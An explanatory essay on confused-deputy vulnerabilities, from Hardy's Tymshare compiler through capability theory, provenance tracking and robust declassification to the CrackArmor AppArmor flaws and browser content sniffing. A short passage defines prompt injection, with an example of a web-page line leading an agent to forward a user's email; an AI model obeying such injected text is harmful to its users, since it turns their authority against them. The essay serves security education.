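# Confused deputies and isolation when untrusted input selects the privileges

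## The original confused deputy and the terms needed to follow it

A program becomes a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to use them on their behalf. The term dates from 1988, when Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described how a compiler had wiped out a company's billing records. The operating system allowed the write after confirming that the compiler had permission, so the records were lost without anyone breaking into the computer.

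Computer security depends largely on separation. An operating system keeps each user's programs out of other users' memory, a web browser keeps a bank's page apart from an advertiser's, and a company gives its payroll clerks and its engineers different accounts. Each compartment has a set of permissions, and some component has to choose which set applies to each piece of incoming work. If that component relies on data an attacker can write, the attacker can influence the choice, and even strong separation between the compartments may then protect very little. Hardy's compiler is a small and complete example of this problem, which has returned in systems built on AI models, where the component often chooses by reading text from strangers.

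### A compiler with two sources of authority

Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and around 1977 it offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was in a directory named SYSX. Users could optionally name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used. The compiler wrote these to a file named STAT, also in SYSX, and that name was fixed in the compiler's code.

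The compiler needed its own permission to write there, so the staff gave it what Tymshare called a "home files license", which let a program write to any file in its home directory. That directory also held BILL, the company's billing information.

Then a user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked it to open the file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's licence and opened the file, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the bills. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, but the analysis is the same either way. The user also did not have to see anything in the file. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that set out much of the field's vocabulary, Saltzer and Schroeder divide security violations into the release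 of information, its modification, and the denial of its use, and they point out that a saboteur need never see the data he changes.

### Repairs that fail

The obvious place to look for the bug is the code that writes debugging output wherever the user asks. Hardy considers several ways the compiler could check the file name first, and each has a problem. It could refuse any name in another directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but no directory of that name existed when the programmers wrote the output code, and someone with legitimate access to SYSX might well want debugging output there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file in the directory, and the compiler's list of forbidden names would need updating every time someone added a file.

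Each of these checks tries to determine from a string whether this user may write to this file, but the string does not contain that information. A list of forbidden names has a further weakness, which Saltzer and Schroeder had already described in general terms. They advise designers to base access on permission and never on exclusion, because a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in, which can go unnoticed in normal use, whereas a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to cause a refusal that somebody soon notices.

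Hardy's answer is that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the staff added the licence, although nobody had changed the code. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then, he adds, the right change was not clear. Meanwhile, the operating system's rules for opening files kept growing. Each clause that let programs open a new category of file created holes in programs that had been secure, and each restriction broke programs with legitimate needs. When Hardy last wrote the rules down, they took fourteen boolean operators ("and"s and "or"s).

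He attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. Users lent it their own authority by running it, and the licence added authority over Tymshare's directory. The compiler was meant to use the licence to write statistics and the user's authority to write debugging output, but it had no way to specify which applied when it asked to open a file.

Tymshare then added one. A new system call, to "switch hats", let the compiler select one of its two authorities explicitly. With the user's authority selected, a request to open BILL would fail, as it should. That was enough for the compiler, but it did not scale. Some of Tymshare's applications turned out to need more than two authorities, and there were kinds of authority that had nothing to do with files and had mechanisms of their own. Hardy reports that nobody saw an obvious way to generalise the call, and that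 the changes spread through the system instead of staying in one place. He came to believe that the name of a file and the permission to write to it should travel together in a single unforgeable reference, a capability. (By 1988 he worked for Key Logic, which had built an operating system on that principle, so he was hardly a disinterested witness. The diagnosis stands without the cure.)

### Principals, authority and domains

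The user and Tymshare are both principals, parties on whose behalf a program acts. A principal can be a person, an organisation or a program. Saltzer and Schroeder also treat a principal as the unit of accountability, so principals need not match people one to one. Someone in charge of valuable data may log in as a second principal with fewer privileges for everyday work, and a committee may form a principal that no single member can use alone.

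Authority is what a principal or program can do to a resource, such as writing to BILL. A privilege domain is the set of permissions that apply together while a piece of work runs. Isolation between domains can be very strong. In a simple hardware version that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, a register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the number of locations beyond it. The processor checks every memory reference against those two numbers, and only a supervisor program can change them, so a user's program cannot bypass the check. The compiler's problem was instead inside its domain, which combined Tymshare's permissions with the user's without isolating them from each other.

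Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call for opening a file. The program supplies a file name but no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails. They compare this to doors without keys that open by themselves whenever someone with the right to enter walks up. Ambient authority is convenient, and harmless enough while all of a program's permissions come from one party. When they come from two parties, the program cannot state whose permission it is using.

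An access control list is a list, kept with a resource, of who may do what to it. Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that such lists do not solve his problem. Suppose every file in SYSX has a list. If the system checks the list for the program making the request, STAT's list must include the compiler, and a user can overwrite the statistics by giving STAT as the debugging file. If the system checks for the user who started the program, STAT's list must include everyone who uses the compiler, and any of them can damage the file directly. If the system requires both the program and the user to be on the list, STAT's list must include the compiler and its users, who can no longer damage the file directly but can still do so through the compiler. None of these arrangements protects the statistics file, though all of them can protect the billing file if its list leaves out the compiler and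 the compiler's users.

Least privilege limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but it does not remove the confusion. Under this principle, which Saltzer and Schroeder apply to every program and every user, each should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit when a question of misuse comes up. The home files licence was too wide by this standard, since the compiler needed to write to one file and could write to a whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have saved the bills. The user could still have overwritten STAT by typing its name, however, because the compiler does need to write there. Hardy reminds anyone who wants to solve the problem without capabilities that this file needs protection too. Miller and colleagues tell a simplified version of the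 story in which writing to the billing file is part of the compiler's job. In that version the compiler has no excess privilege to remove, and the user still destroys the bills.

### The reference monitor

Perhaps, then, the checking was too weak. The classic standard for strong checking comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which a panel of specialists produced for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and the panel assumed that some of them might write programs to attack it. The study's central idea was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the user or program is allowed to do.

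Anderson sets three requirements for a mechanism of this kind. It must be tamper-proof, because anyone who can alter it can remove the security it provides. It must always run. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for believing that it works in all cases. The security kernel is the software part of the mechanism, together with the related access controls.

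The demand for smallness came from experience with testing systems by attacking them. "Tiger teams" of specialists tried to break into systems to expose their flaws. Anderson knew of no team that had failed, but a team that found no flaws would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

Commercial systems of the day did badly on all of these requirements. Anderson's example is the Honeywell 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, acting as a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with this check suspended, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the supervisor itself as the mechanism would not solve the problem, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions,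 far too many to analyze completely. On tampering, Anderson only mentions the attackers who had already broken in.

The companion volume, Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, describes a problem very close to Hardy's, about five years before the loss at Tymshare. It explains that on most systems a service routine of the operating system cannot determine who called it, so it cannot check whether the parameters it receives are proper for that caller. The panel wanted any program that runs on a user's behalf, including the operating system, to have only that user's authority. Applied to the compiler, this rule would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics unless every user had permission to write to STAT. The rule does not work well for a deputy that needs authority its users lack.

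A full reference monitor would not by itself have prevented the Tymshare failure either. The system did check the request to open BILL, and it allowed the request in accordance with its rules. Anderson states explicitly that the concept assumes other measures positively identify every user at all times. A monitor enforces a domain's limits once something else has determined which domain applies.

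### How a system picks the domain

The selector is the component that chooses which privileges to use for a request. It can base that choice on an authenticated identity, a fixed entry point or the content of the request, and the basis it uses matters a good deal for security.

Logging in is the familiar case of selection by identity. The user gives a name and proves it with a password, and the system starts work in the domain that belongs to that name. Nothing the user later submits as data changes the domain. Impersonation is still possible. Saltzer and Schroeder cite a study of about 300 user-chosen passwords, in which more than half were short enough to guess by trying every possibility or came from the owner's name, telephone number or something similar. But an impersonator has to obtain or guess a credential, and writing a persuasive request doesn't help with that.

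With a fixed entry point, the caller chooses whether to call, but the owner of the called program has already decided which permissions the call brings with it. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protected subsystems, which are bundles of programs and data that outsiders can use only by calling designated entry points. In one of their examples, a subsystem holds an instructor's grade records, and a student may look up his own grades or a histogram of the class but not anyone else's grades. When a call arrives, the processor switches to the subsystem's domain and begins at the agreed address, so that only the owner's code runs with the owner's permissions.

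A content-based selector sets permissions according to what the requester sends, so the requester's data can affect the outcome. The Tymshare compiler is an example, although it resembles the service counter in that the user started it in the approved way and the licence came with it. The request then relied on the user's authority if the file name was an ordinary one among the user's own files, and on the licence if the name was in SYSX, so the user in effect chose the authority by typing the name. Saltzer and Schroeder had seen the danger in outline, warning that a system must carefully control the arguments that pass from one domain to another.

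Untrusted input is data that an attacker may have written or altered. A content-based selector that serves the public can hardly avoid such input, because it works by reading requests. Engineers know how to isolate domains strongly from one another, and they have mathematically proved that a few kernels enforce this isolation. How much does the isolation protect when untrusted input helps decide which domain a request goes to? Under what conditions, if any, can a system that selects by content match the isolation a kernel provides?

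### Terms from AI

These questions have become pressing with AI, which often reads a request and decides what to do about it in a single step. A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more of it. Its input, the prompt, commonly joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched documents into one sequence, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data.

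A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, for instance to search the web, send an email or run a program. An agent is a system in which a language model pursues a task over several steps, choosing tools and acting on what they return. AI researchers also use "capabilities" to mean things a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. That sense is unrelated to Hardy's unforgeable references, and "ability" is a safer word for it.

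A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, such as harmful and harmless, usually after training on labelled examples. A router picks which of several models will answer a request, often to avoid using an expensive model for easy questions.

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text in the material it reads as if that text were an instruction. For example, a line in a web page might lead an agent to forward its user's email. Developers have been training models to resist it, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the share of attacks that succeed has fallen over time.

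## What capabilities prevent and what they leave open

Hardy wanted to combine a file's name with the permission to write to it in a single unforgeable reference, called a capability. A program can hold, use and pass on a capability, but it cannot make one from a file's name alone, because the operating system or the programming language keeps capabilities apart from ordinary data. In such a system, a program can therefore refer only to files it has permission to use.

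### Naming and permission in one reference

On a capability system, Tymshare would have installed the compiler with a single capability, for writing to STAT. A user who wanted debugging output would choose a file, and the user's command program would use the user's authority to obtain a capability for that file and pass it to the compiler. The compiler would keep the two capabilities in separate variables, writing statistics with the one from Tymshare and debugging output with the one from the request.

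With capabilities, a user can't send debugging output into the billing file, BILL, without supplying a capability for it, which the user doesn't have. Typing the file's name gives the compiler only a string, which it no longer turns into an open file. The same requirement protects STAT, a file that the compiler has to write to and that access control lists could not protect. The compiler doesn't need a list of sensitive file names or a check on who is asking.

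Miller and colleagues trace this protection to two properties. "No designation without authority" means that a program that can refer to a resource also has the authority to use it. "No ambient authority" means that a program has to select the authority it uses for each access. A system of access control lists cannot have the first property because each list is stored with the file and refers to users. Users therefore need a separate way to refer to the file, such as a name, which carries no permission. A capability is held by the user and refers to the file, so one reference can both identify the file and authorize access to it.

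Removing ambient authority helps even if names and permissions stay separate, but less than combining them would. A compiler that holds one permission for billing and accepts another from the user for debugging output is safe as long as it uses each only for its own purpose. But if it tries every permission it holds on whatever resource the user names, it is as easy to mislead as Hardy's compiler. Miller and colleagues accordingly rate systems with ambient authority as dangerous, systems without it as better, and systems in which designation also carries authority as best. Systems of the last kind necessarily lack ambient authority, because every request has to designate a resource, and doing so selects the authority to use.

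Miller and colleagues argue that most capability systems can confine and revoke capabilities, contrary to the long-standing criticism that any holder can pass on copies and nobody can take them back. They say the criticism is true of physical keys. In most capability systems, however, Alice can give Bob her capability for a file only if she already holds a capability that reaches Bob, so an administrator can confine a program by giving it no connection to outsiders. If Alice may want to revoke Bob's access later, she gives him a capability for a small forwarding program that passes his requests on to the file. When she tells the forwarder to stop, Bob still has his capability but can no longer use it to reach the file.

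In *ACLs Don't* (2009), a report from HP Laboratories, Tyler Close argues more generally that access control lists cannot support correct decisions once more than two principals take part, because the system loses information it needs as messages pass from one party to the next. At Tymshare, the operating system could identify the compiler as the requester but had no record that the user had picked the file name. In a mailing-list debate over a browser standard, Close traces the fault to the step where a program copies an identifier from a response into a request. A capability survives that step because the permission travels inside the message. Close's argument does not rule out a system that keeps its lists and separately records who influenced each value.

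Capabilities also do not stop a programmer from recreating the confused deputy problem. When Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, asked researchers for a proof that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy, William Leslie replied that it can, because a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let the client choose one. Mark Miller, the first author of the 2003 paper, added that its argument covers deputies that designate things only by capability. He said this restriction is so severe that many normal deputies do not meet it, although he thinks most of them are safe anyway.

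Leslie's table is a small example of a selector. The client supplies a choice but no authority, and the deputy uses its own authority to act on that choice.

### A definition of freedom from confused-deputy attacks

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) had already given a formal account of this gap, using a very small programming language to compare the two approaches. Every memory location has an owner, and principals have an order of authority. Code running for a principal may write to a location only if that principal ranks at least as high as the owner. The language leaves reading almost unrestricted because the paper concerns damage to data, not disclosure.

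The language has two sets of rules. Under access control, the system checks the running code's authority each time the code writes. Under capabilities, the system checks earlier, whenever a computation produces a write capability, and halts the program if the running code isn't entitled to that capability. Code can therefore never hold a reference that it may not use. Rajani and colleagues prove that the capability rules are strictly tighter. A program that stores a forbidden reference without writing through it runs to completion under access control but halts under capabilities.

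They also prove that neither set of rules lets code write beyond its own authority. This does not prevent confused deputy attacks, because the deputy has the authority to make the harmful write. A definition of the attack therefore has to consider who influenced the result.

Theirs starts with a program that has a gap in it. The attacker may put any code in the gap, and that code runs with the attacker's authority. The definition also assumes a set of locations that the attacker would like to change. Let H′(r) be the value in location r when the program finishes. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks, from a given starting memory, if at least one of two conditions holds for every location r in the set, whatever the attacker put in the gap:

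1. *No adversary control.* If the attacker had put any other code in the gap and the program had finished with memory H″, the location would hold the same value: H″(r) = H′(r).
2. *Direct adversary write.* Some code, running alone with the attacker's authority from the same starting memory, could finish with a memory H‴ in which the location holds that value: H‴(r) = H′(r).

In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker affects a location through the deputy and produces a value there that the attacker could not have produced alone. This definition excludes locations whose values the attacker cannot affect, since nobody has attacked them, and values the attacker could have written unaided, since those required no deputy.

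In a simplified version of the compiler attack, the compiler reads a source program and an output location from two places the caller can write, then puts the compiled program in the output location. Under access control, the caller can name a protected location and control what ends up there by changing the source program. The caller could not have written that result directly, so the program has an attack. Under capabilities, the caller cannot name the protected location, because the system halts the caller's code when it computes the reference. Any reference that does reach the compiler is one the caller could have used to write the result directly.

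Rajani and colleagues call this kind of attack *explicit designation*, meaning that the deputy gets its reference to the target from the attacker. In *implicit designation*, the deputy already has the reference, and the attacker influences what the deputy does with it. Capabilities stop attacks by explicit designation, but a counterexample in the paper proves that they do not stop all attacks by implicit designation.

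In one counterexample, a deputy copies whatever the attacker wrote in one location into a protected location. The paper compares this to SQL injection, in which a web server passes hostile input to a database that trusts the server. In another counterexample, a reference to the protected location is already in memory when the program starts, and the deputy writes the attacker's value through it. The most useful counterexample for studying selectors lets the attacker choose only between two values.

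### The attacker's one bit

The program, with its two locations renamed for readability, is this:

```
1   [attacker's code]
2   if flag
3      then ledger := 41
4      else ledger := 42
```

The attacker can write to `flag` but not to `ledger`. Lines 2 to 4 belong to a trusted program that can write to both. Suppose `ledger` starts at 0 and the capability rules are in force.

On line 1 the attacker's code sets `flag` to true. The attacker has authority over `flag`, so the system allows it.

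On line 2 the trusted program reads `flag` and gets the value true. The capability check applies to references, and true is not a reference, so the value is not checked. The program takes the first branch.

On line 3, the trusted program uses a capability for `ledger` that its author put in the code. The system confirms that the program is entitled to this capability, and `ledger` becomes 41.

Line 4 does not run. If the attacker had set `flag` to false, line 4 would have run instead of line 3, the same check would have succeeded, and `ledger` would have become 42.

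Now apply the definition to the run that ended in 41. The no-control condition fails, since different attacker code would have left 42. The direct-write condition fails too, because the attacker has no authority over `ledger` and, acting alone, could only have left it at 0. The program therefore contains a confused-deputy attack. (If `ledger` had started at 41, the attacker could have set `flag` to false and the same reasoning would apply to 42.)

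The attacker never held a reference to `ledger`, named it or passed anything that resembled a reference to it. The attacker's influence was also narrow, because the trusted program's author wrote both possible outcomes and no setting of `flag` could have put 43 in the ledger. But the attacker still decided which outcome occurred, in a location that the rules reserve for others.

A small change turns the program into a choice between privileges. Line 3 now writes a 1 to one protected location and line 4 writes a 1 to a different one. Both locations start at 0, and the deputy holds capabilities for both. The attacker's bit then determines which capability the deputy uses, and the definition fails for whichever location changes, by the same argument as before. Replacing `flag` with the text of a request, the `if` with any procedure that chooses a branch based on the text, and the two branches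 with two sets of permissions gives a content-based selector. The capability check confirms that the deputy may use either set, but it doesn't test why the deputy used one rather than the other.

Rajani and colleagues give two conditions under which capabilities prevent every attack in the little language. The deputy's code must contain no capability for any protected location that the attacker wants to change, and memory must contain none at the start. A deputy that meets these conditions never writes to such a location, so the guarantee covers only deputies that have no authority over those locations to misuse. Rajani and colleagues concede that these restrictions make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

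How far this contradicts the earlier literature depends partly on what "confused deputy" means. Rajani and colleagues read the 2003 paper as suggesting that confused-deputy attacks are impossible where designation carries authority, but the paper rules out only the common type, in which somebody designates a resource they should not reach. It also acknowledges that no security model can prevent people from writing bad programs. Karp defines a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. The program with the flag may not fit that definition, because its own author designated `ledger`. Either way, the attacker still decides what happens to `ledger`, so the system's owner has the same reason to care.

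### Tracking who influenced a value

The capability check covers only references, so the natural remedy is to check ordinary values too. Rajani and colleagues return to access control and present two versions that add provenance, a record of which principals have influenced a piece of data.

*Explicit provenance tracking* gives each computed value a label that ranks no higher than the owner of any location the program read to compute it. Constants in the program's own text get the highest label. When code writes to a location, the program stops if the label on either the value or the reference ranks too low for the location's owner. This catches the deputy that copies the attacker's data into a protected location, because the data has the attacker's label. It misses the program with the flag, because `flag` determined only which line ran and contributed to neither 41 nor 42. Both numbers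 come from the trusted program's text, so they have the highest label.

*Full provenance tracking* adds a label for the program's current position. When the program enters a branch or loop, the system lowers this label to reflect whatever influenced the condition, then restores the old label when the program leaves. A write must pass checks on the position, the value and the reference. In the program with the flag, the condition on line 2 came from a location the attacker can write. The position label therefore drops on lines 3 and 4, so the system stops the program before either number reaches `ledger`.

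The guarantee for explicit tracking still requires that the deputy's code contain no capability for a protected target. It relaxes the condition on memory slightly by allowing all but protected locations to hold such capabilities at the start. Full tracking needs no assumption about the program or its memory, and Rajani and colleagues prove that it prevents every attack their definition covers. However, it has more runtime overhead and can be far less efficient than explicit tracking.

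Each mechanism also stops some harmless programs, though not the same ones. If a deputy always writes a 1 to the same protected location, the attacker can affect neither the location nor the number. The capability rules still halt the run if the attacker's code merely computes a forbidden reference, whereas full tracking lets the program finish. A program with no attacker's code may copy a value from a less trusted location to a more trusted one that it is allowed to write. The capability rules allow this, but both kinds of tracking forbid it. Only full tracking forbids the 41-or-42 program when no attacker's code runs, because a less trusted value still decides what goes into a more trusted location.

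Because of that last refusal, full tracking blocks any selector that reads requests from the public and then decides which privileges to exercise, whether or not a particular request is hostile. Such a system can't do any work unless somebody makes an exception.

The exception is called endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat less trusted data as trusted. Even the compiler needs an endorsement. In Rajani and colleagues' version, the compiler charges according to the source program, which the customer writes, so the customer influences the billing file. Under the strict definition, this is an attack, although it is what the company wants. They therefore let the programmer mark a step as endorsed, and apply the definition only to the stretches of program between endorsed steps. Once the billing step is marked, the fee can depend on the customer's program, but the attack through the output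 file still counts because it occurs in a step that nobody endorsed.

This scheme does not test whether an endorsement is wise. If a customer could write a source program that made the billing formula return zero, the compiler would still count as free of confused-deputy attacks by definition, because the flaw would be inside the endorsed step. The proof for full tracking has the same limit. If a programmer endorses a selector's verdict, the theorem does not protect that verdict, though it still protects everything else.

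### Release that an attacker cannot steer

An attacker may want a deputy to reveal data rather than alter it. The classic requirement for secrecy is noninterference, which means that secret data must not affect anything the public can see. Useful programs rarely meet it. A login page, for instance, reveals whether a password guess was right. Programming languages that track secrecy therefore offer a statement, usually called *declassify*, that makes a secret value public. An attacker who can influence that statement may learn more than the programmer intended.

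Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition against this in 2001, which they called robust declassification. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, restate it for a simple programming language and show how to enforce it before a program runs. A program may release information, but an attacker must have no control over whether it does so or over what it releases. It follows that an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches. Their smallest example is one line long:

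```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here `z` is secret and `y` is public. An attacker who can change `x` controls whether the release happens, and one who can change `z`, perhaps by getting another secret copied into it, controls what is released. If the attacker can change neither, the release is robust.

The formal test for robustness compares attacks. Suppose two memories are identical except that `z` is 2 in one and 3 in the other. An attacker who sets `x` to false sees the same thing in both cases, so cannot tell the memories apart. The program is robust only if no other attack can tell them apart either. Setting `x` to true reveals a 2 in one case and a 3 in the other, so a program that lets the attacker set `x` is not robust.

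To enforce the condition, the language permits *declassify* only on trusted data, and only at points in the program where untrusted data did not affect whether execution got there. An earlier system of Zdancewic's imposed only the second requirement. It accepted a program in which the attacker's flag determined which of two secrets was copied into a variable, and the next line released that variable unconditionally. The attacker could therefore choose which secret the program released. A reviewer who examines only the point where a system uses a privilege can miss a selector in the same way.

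Robustness, like full provenance tracking, forbids some things that people want. Myers and colleagues describe a seller with two pieces of confidential information and a customer who pays for one of them. The customer's choice determines what the program releases, which violates robustness. The program can reasonably endorse the choice because the seller doesn't mind which piece the customer buys, but it must do so at a point the attacker cannot influence. Otherwise the attacker would decide whether the endorsement took place. Myers and colleagues call the relaxed condition, which allows such endorsements, qualified robustness.

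A harder case arises when one of the outcomes is forbidden. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, give the example of a service that holds old data, which anyone may have, and new data under embargo:

```
if request_time >= embargo_time
   then return declassify(new_data)
   else return old_data
```

If the requester supplies `request_time`, the requester decides which policy applies. If an embargo ends at noon, a requester who writes "1 p.m." at 10 a.m. gets the new data two hours early. The comparison works correctly, and the service is entitled to read both sets of data. Even perfect separation between the two sets would not help, because the service applies the wrong policy.

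The repair is what Askarov and Myers call a checked endorsement. The service first compares the request time with a clock that the requester cannot alter. If the request time is later than the clock's time, the service returns the old data. Otherwise it treats the request time as trusted and compares it with the end of the embargo. At 10 a.m., a request marked "1 p.m." fails the first check. A request marked "9 a.m." passes, but 9 a.m. is before the embargo ends, so the service again returns the old data.

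The requester can still choose which data to get after the repair. At 12:30 p.m., a request marked 11 a.m. returns the old data, and one marked 12:15 p.m. returns the new. Both are now open to everyone, so the choice does no harm. The check limits the requester to options they are entitled to, and it can do so because it compares the untrusted value with something trusted and gives an exact answer. Askarov and Myers reject programs whose checks don't meet these conditions. One such program endorses a value if it equals a second value, but the attacker controls both and can always make them match.

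Their paper also fixes a flaw in the older definitions, which counted any program that never finishes as robust, even if it leaked secrets while it ran. The flaw mattered in practice because servers are meant to run indefinitely.

### Endorsing only what the provider could read

Endorsement can itself create a vulnerability. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) gives the example of a password checker that satisfies the earlier rules. It takes a guess from an untrusted user, endorses it, compares it with the stored password and declassifies the result. The programmer has labelled the guess as secret, at the same level as the password, which seems prudent but allows faulty or malicious code elsewhere in the program to pass the stored password itself as the guess. The comparison then succeeds, and someone who never knew the password logs in.

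A sealed-bid auction can go wrong in a similar way. Alice sends a bid to an auctioneer whom both bidders trust. The auctioneer endorses it and broadcasts it sealed, so Bob has it but cannot read it. Bob's program adds 1 to the sealed bid and submits the result as his own. The auctioneer endorses that too, then opens both bids, and Bob wins by the smallest possible margin without knowing Alice's bid beforehand. The opening satisfies robust declassification because both bids count as trusted by then. The error came earlier, when the auctioneer endorsed a bid that Bob himself could not have read.

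Cecchetti and colleagues therefore add a condition called transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse information only if whoever provided it could read it. The password checker must now give the guess a label that the guesser can read, so code can no longer substitute the stored password for the guess. In the auction, each bid gets a label that its own bidder can read. Bob's doctored bid depends on Alice's secret, which Bob cannot read, so the auctioneer cannot endorse the bid.

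Robust declassification and transparent endorsement together make up nonmalleable information flow. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into another with a related meaning. Cecchetti and colleagues prove that every program their language accepts has nonmalleable information flow, including programs that both declassify and endorse. They also implemented the rules in a Haskell library and used it to protect the password check in a small web application for sharing memos.

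The new condition concerns what the provider of a value could know, so a false value can satisfy it. In the embargo service, the request time is public and the requester can read it, so trusted code may endorse it under these rules without checking the clock. If it does, a requester who writes "1 p.m." at 10 a.m. still gets the new data.

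## Operating systems, browsers and cloud services that let attackers choose the privileges

Like the embargo service, deployed systems have often mistakenly let a value from the requester determine which rules apply. In different systems, that value has been an open file, the first few bytes of an upload, a field in a login token, or the name of a role in a cloud account.

### Privileges that come with the program file

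Unix can set a program's privileges without regard to the content of a request. A program normally runs with the permissions of the user who starts it. If an administrator marks the program's file as *setuid*, it runs with the permissions of the file's owner instead. The owner is usually root, which can do almost anything on the machine. The command for changing a password works this way because it has to edit a file that ordinary users may not edit.

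SELinux, an access control system in the Linux kernel that Android and Red Hat's distributions use, labels every process and file. The administrator's policy states which domain a process enters when it runs a program file with a given label, and which files can serve as an entrance to each domain. A program may ask for a different domain, but it can enter that domain only if the policy allows it.

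Both are fixed entry points, but the caller still supplies the command's arguments, working directory, open files and environment, a list of named settings that each program passes to the programs it starts. Linux removes the most dangerous environment settings before a setuid program's own code runs, and SELinux disconnects inherited files that the new domain isn't allowed to use. SELinux's filter doesn't stop a confused deputy, because the deputy's domain is allowed to use the file.

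### CrackArmor

AppArmor is a Linux security module that limits each program to the actions listed in a profile. Ubuntu, Debian and SUSE turn it on by default. *CrackArmor*, a March 2026 advisory from the security company Qualys, describes nine flaws in AppArmor, only one of which is a confused deputy. Six are memory errors, in which the kernel reads or writes outside the memory it set aside, uses or frees memory it has already released, or fails to release memory it has finished with. The other two are a recursion with no limit, which can crash the machine, and an infinite loop.

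Press reports blurred the distinction between the confused deputy and the memory errors. The Hacker News' *Nine CrackArmor Flaws* called all nine flaws confused deputies. The company's own announcement, Abbasi's *CrackArmor*, encouraged the mistake by opening with "confused deputy vulnerabilities" in the plural. A programmer can fix a memory error by correcting the faulty code, but the confused deputy would have existed even if AppArmor had contained no memory errors.

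Administrators load, replace and remove profiles by writing to three special files. Any user could open these files for writing, but the kernel checked privileges when a process tried to write and rejected writes from unprivileged processes. On Unix, however, a process can pass an open file to another program. An unprivileged user could therefore open one of the special files, pass it to a privileged program and get that program to write to it. The kernel made the change because the program writing to the file was privileged.

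When a process wrote to one of AppArmor's control files, the kernel selected the privileges to apply by checking those of the writing process. The attacker could not forge those privileges but could choose which process did the writing. An open file on Unix is normally close to a capability, because the kernel checks permission when the file is opened and the holder can then use it or pass it on. AppArmor's control files identified what to change but did not carry permission to change it, which came instead from the writer's ambient authority. Qualys recognised the pattern from earlier Linux kernel flaws, including ones reported in 2012, 2013 and 2025.

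The attack needed a privileged program that would write the attacker's text unchanged. Qualys found that `su`, a standard command for switching between users, could do this. An ordinary user could use it to remove the profiles protecting the printing and logging services, or to load a profile that blocked all remote logins. The user could also get around Ubuntu's restrictions on user namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process administrator-like powers inside its own environment.

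Qualys also used control of the profiles to gain full root access, even though the kind of profile it used can only remove permissions. The program `sudo` lets authorised users run commands as root, and it emails the administrator when something goes wrong. It normally drops its root privileges before starting the mail program. The attacker's profile prevented this, but `sudo` continued anyway, so the mail program ran as root with settings the attacker had supplied through environment variables. The attack required a mail server that Ubuntu no longer installs by default. An AI security tool had independently found the same error in `sudo`, and the `sudo` maintainer had fixed it in November 2025.

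Other ways to gain root exploited the memory errors. These errors are in the code that handles profiles, and on an ordinary machine an unprivileged user could submit a profile only through the confused deputy. Containers package software to run in partial isolation on a shared kernel. Two weeks later, Qualys pointed out to the kernel's maintainers that some containers may manage their own profiles, so an attacker inside one can reach the memory errors directly.

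The repair makes the kernel check the privileges of whoever opened a control file as well as those of the process writing to it. The kernel accepts a change only if the writer's privileges are a subset of the opener's, so an ordinary user can no longer open the file and get a root program to make the change by writing to it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-23268 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, stopping ordinary users from opening the control files would have broken legitimate uses, because some processes without root privileges need to load profiles into their own policy namespaces.

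Canonical's *AppArmor vulnerability fixes available* also announced a change to `su`. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, describes that change as a mitigation and urges users to install the kernel update too. Both are useful because another cooperative program could have been used instead of `su`. Abbasi dates the flaw to 2017 and counts more than 12.6 million business systems with AppArmor on by default. That figure measures exposure, not the number of systems attacked.

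### Browsers that guessed a file's type

A web browser gives each website its own privilege domain, so that a script from one site cannot read a user's pages on another. A file's type determines whether it can use that domain. An HTML page can contain scripts, which run with the authority of the site that served the page, but a picture cannot. Servers label each file with its type, but some labels are wrong or missing. Browsers therefore began to guess the type from a file's first bytes, a practice called content sniffing.

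Content sniffing by browsers is risky on any site that accepts uploads. The site may classify a file as a harmless document and serve it under that label, but the browser may then inspect the contents and treat the file as a web page. Barth, Caballero and Song (2009), in *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers*, modelled how four major browsers classified files and compared the models with the upload filters on real sites. Their best-known example was software for managing submissions to academic conferences. An author could upload a paper that a reviewer's browser would run as a web page, which would then submit a glowing review in the reviewer's name.

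The browser selected the privileges by guessing the file's type from bytes that the uploader had written. According to *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016), the attacker can then read the user's data on the site hosting the upload and do whatever the user can do there. The paper adds that a browser may also mistake an upload for an active type other than HTML, which creates different problems.

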